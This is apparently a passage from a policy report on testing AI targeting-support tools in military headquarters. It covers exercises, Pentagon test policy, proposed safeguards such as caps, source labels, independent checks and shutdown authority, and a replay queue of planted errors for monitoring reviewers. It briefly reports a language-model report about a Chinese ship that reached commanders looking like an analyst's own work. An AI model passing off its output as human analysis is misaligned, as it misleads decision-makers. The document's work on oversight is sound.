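MASH came closer to real work because one tool's output fed the next. The tools identified what a crew could do about a target, chose a suitable weapon or other capability, and built a plan around it. Errors can accumulate from step to step. If the errors in three steps are independent and nobody corrects them, 91% of the final plans are right when each step is right 97% of the time, and 73% are right when each step is right 90% of the time.

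One captain said that a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could complete five or six in that time. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports that developers sat directly behind the operators and changed the software as they worked. A headquarters under fire could not expect that support. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports Ohlund as saying that early trends showed much faster decisions but that the data analysis was not finished. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that another DASH gathered data on operators' workload, but it gives no performance figures.

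None of the published accounts describes an enemy deceiving the software, a sudden loss of communications or a crew short of sleep. The organisers of DASH 3 announced the effects of bad weather manually because their software could not fully simulate them. The DASH results therefore support claims about fast planning with clean data much better than claims about intelligence work in a large war.

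### Army exercises

The Army's trials of its new command network included some of the stresses that DASH left out, such as jamming in the fourth Ivy Sting exercise, which lasted more than two weeks, and an opposing force at Fort Irwin. These trials are much better tests of whether equipment works in the field than DASH, which was held in a room in Las Vegas.

They are weaker as experiments on decisions. The Army hasn't published a comparison with similar units that lacked the system, or counts of how often staff accepted wrong advice. Two weeks in the field probably tired the participants, but the public accounts don't include their hours of sleep. An opposing force can also try to deceive a division without anyone recording whether the deception caused software errors or misled users.

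The old artillery simulation with soldiers of the 82nd Airborne Division offers a model for filling this gap, because when the researchers called for fire on a hospital, they knew the right answer each time. An Army exercise could include similar requests and give AI support to a randomly chosen half of the staffs. This would add little to the cost, because the controllers already know where the opposing force is.

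### Pentagon guidance and a smaller test office

The Department of Defense has published much of what a realistic trial requires. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI, which means testing a system with its users in realistic conditions. Testers must assess the human-machine team, including whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. They must withhold from the developers an independent set of test data that includes examples unlike the training data. They must also test how well the system survives attack, including data poisoning and attempts to fool the model. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development.

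However, the manual excludes generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures for it mature. It therefore offers useful principles for testing the language models in Maven, but no binding procedure. Rosen and Anderson-Samways identify a similar gap in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, which does not cover decision-support systems. They want the Pentagon to test such systems in realistic simulations, including under time pressure.

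In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing to cut its staff by about half, from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader), according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). Reports of a cut of about three-quarters seem to start from the 126 civilian posts the office was authorised to fill. Hegseth said a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

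The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 a year later, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. According to the article, staff also reported a lack of expertise in electronic warfare, which matters for any trial that includes jamming. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. The auditors warned that troops might receive weapons with undocumented faults, but did not identify a case in which this had happened.

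Hegseth defended the general approach in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument is reasonable for equipment that troops need immediately and can test as they use it. It is weaker for software whose errors users may not notice, because the acquisition risk then becomes operational risk.

Outsiders can now check less of this work. The test office has put its annual reports, including ones that had been public for years, behind a login for Pentagon staff, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defence official said the reason was that adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses. That danger is real, but an army can publish a trial's design and overall error rates without revealing how to defeat the system.

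### Turning results into rules

If a team stays within the error limit when it is rested and connected, but exceeds it when it is tired and has lost communications, the army can forbid using the AI under those conditions, or add a rule and repeat part of the trial to see whether it helps. No public trial appears to have tested the following six rules in a headquarters, so the evidence for them is indirect. One objection to all six is that they let a less careful enemy act faster.

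A volume cap limits how many nominations enter review. For the ten reviewers in the earlier queue calculation, a cap of about 1,300 a day would keep the average wait to about seven minutes, but some real launchers would go unexamined if the software ranked them too low. An enemy without a cap might strike more targets, but only if he has enough weapons. Warnings of incoming fire should be exempt from the cap.

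Source labels would show when a sensor made the original observation, where each claim came from, and whether a person or a language model wrote the text. The false report about the Chinese ship looked like an analyst's own work when it reached commanders, and a label could have shown that it wasn't. Software can fill in most labels automatically, much as the checks added to Maven after Minab flag inconsistent intelligence, so labeling would slow operations only slightly. Clutter on the screen is a bigger drawback. Labels may also make people trust a recommendation more without helping them judge it, so a trial should compare errors with and without labels.

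In an independent check, a reviewer examines the original evidence before seeing the machine's answer or a colleague's. Two people who each catch 70 of 100 errors would together miss only nine, unless they rely on the same mistaken record, as staff did at Minab. A second full check of each nomination would halve the number a staff can handle, and the delay could lose fleeting targets. At the departure rate assumed earlier, an extra ten minutes lets 29% of the launchers escape. The second check is therefore best kept for fixed targets, places near civilians and startling claims such as the one about the ship's cargo.

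Rest schedules have the best scientific support, at least for their effect on people, but they require more staff. Moving ten round-the-clock reviewing posts from twelve-hour to eight-hour shifts takes 30 people instead of 20. A commander could fairly object that sending people to bed during an attack loses tempo. Short sleep did help the simulated artillery unit for the first two or three days, so an exception of a day or two may make sense if the order gives the date when normal sleep resumes.

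A manual fallback is a way of working without the system, using recent paper copies of the map and the list of sites that forces must not strike. The Berlin students' difficulties after their aid disappeared suggest that staff have to practise it. If practising for 4% of working time is enough to keep the skill, then on the earlier figures for a staff that had come to depend on AI, the benefit outweighs the time spent once the system is down for more than about 2% of the time, or half an hour a day. Objections about tempo are weak, because a staff that can't work without the system loses all its tempo when an enemy cuts the link.

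The army should also write down when staff must switch the system off, and who may do so. Maven's low detection scores in Ukraine in early 2022 would have justified suspending some of its functions until suppliers had retrained the models. The Pentagon's manual requires testers to support ways of disengaging a fielded system or returning it to an earlier version or safer mode. A shift leader should have the authority to switch the system off, because a commander demanding targets has a reason to leave it on.

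The objection about tempo is strongest here. An enemy could release decoys to trigger a shutdown, and a unit may still find more with a poor model than with none, as the cut-off battalion did. A partial shutdown would often be better. The software could still suggest where to look, while people make every nomination from the original images.

### Monitoring with known errors

A trial result goes out of date as the enemy, the software and the staff change. A unit can use a replay queue to track how well people are still checking the AI's output. This is a set of old cases with known answers that looks like the real queue but has no connection to live operations. The separation is essential because a false target in the live queue could lead to a real strike.

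Suppose the controllers place 50 known errors in the queue and reviewers catch 40. The catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. That estimate is precise enough to detect a collapse in checking but not a small decline. The unit would need roughly 250 errors to narrow the margin to about five percentage points either way. It also can't use the 50 errors to rank individual reviewers, since each of 20 reviewers would see only two or three.

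The queue also needs correct recommendations, or reviewers will learn to reject everything. Checking 450 correct recommendations and 50 wrong ones takes about 83 hours at ten minutes each. Spread over a month, that is about 1% of the time of ten reviewers on duty around the clock. Responses to the 450 correct recommendations also show whether staff have begun to reject good advice.

A unit can use the score to decide when to slow its use of the AI or switch it off. If the true catch rate is 80%, reviewers will catch 35 or fewer of the 50 errors about 6% of the time by chance. If the rate has fallen to 60%, they will score that low about 95% of the time. A score of 35 or lower is therefore a reasonable trigger for a second test and a lower volume cap, but not for punishing anyone.

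Staff may recognise an old case or take more care when they suspect a test, so the replay score is probably too favourable. The replay also covers only known kinds of error. To check for both problems, a separate team can re-examine a random sample of live decisions each week, including nominations that staff rejected, along with a random sample of pictures the software never flagged.
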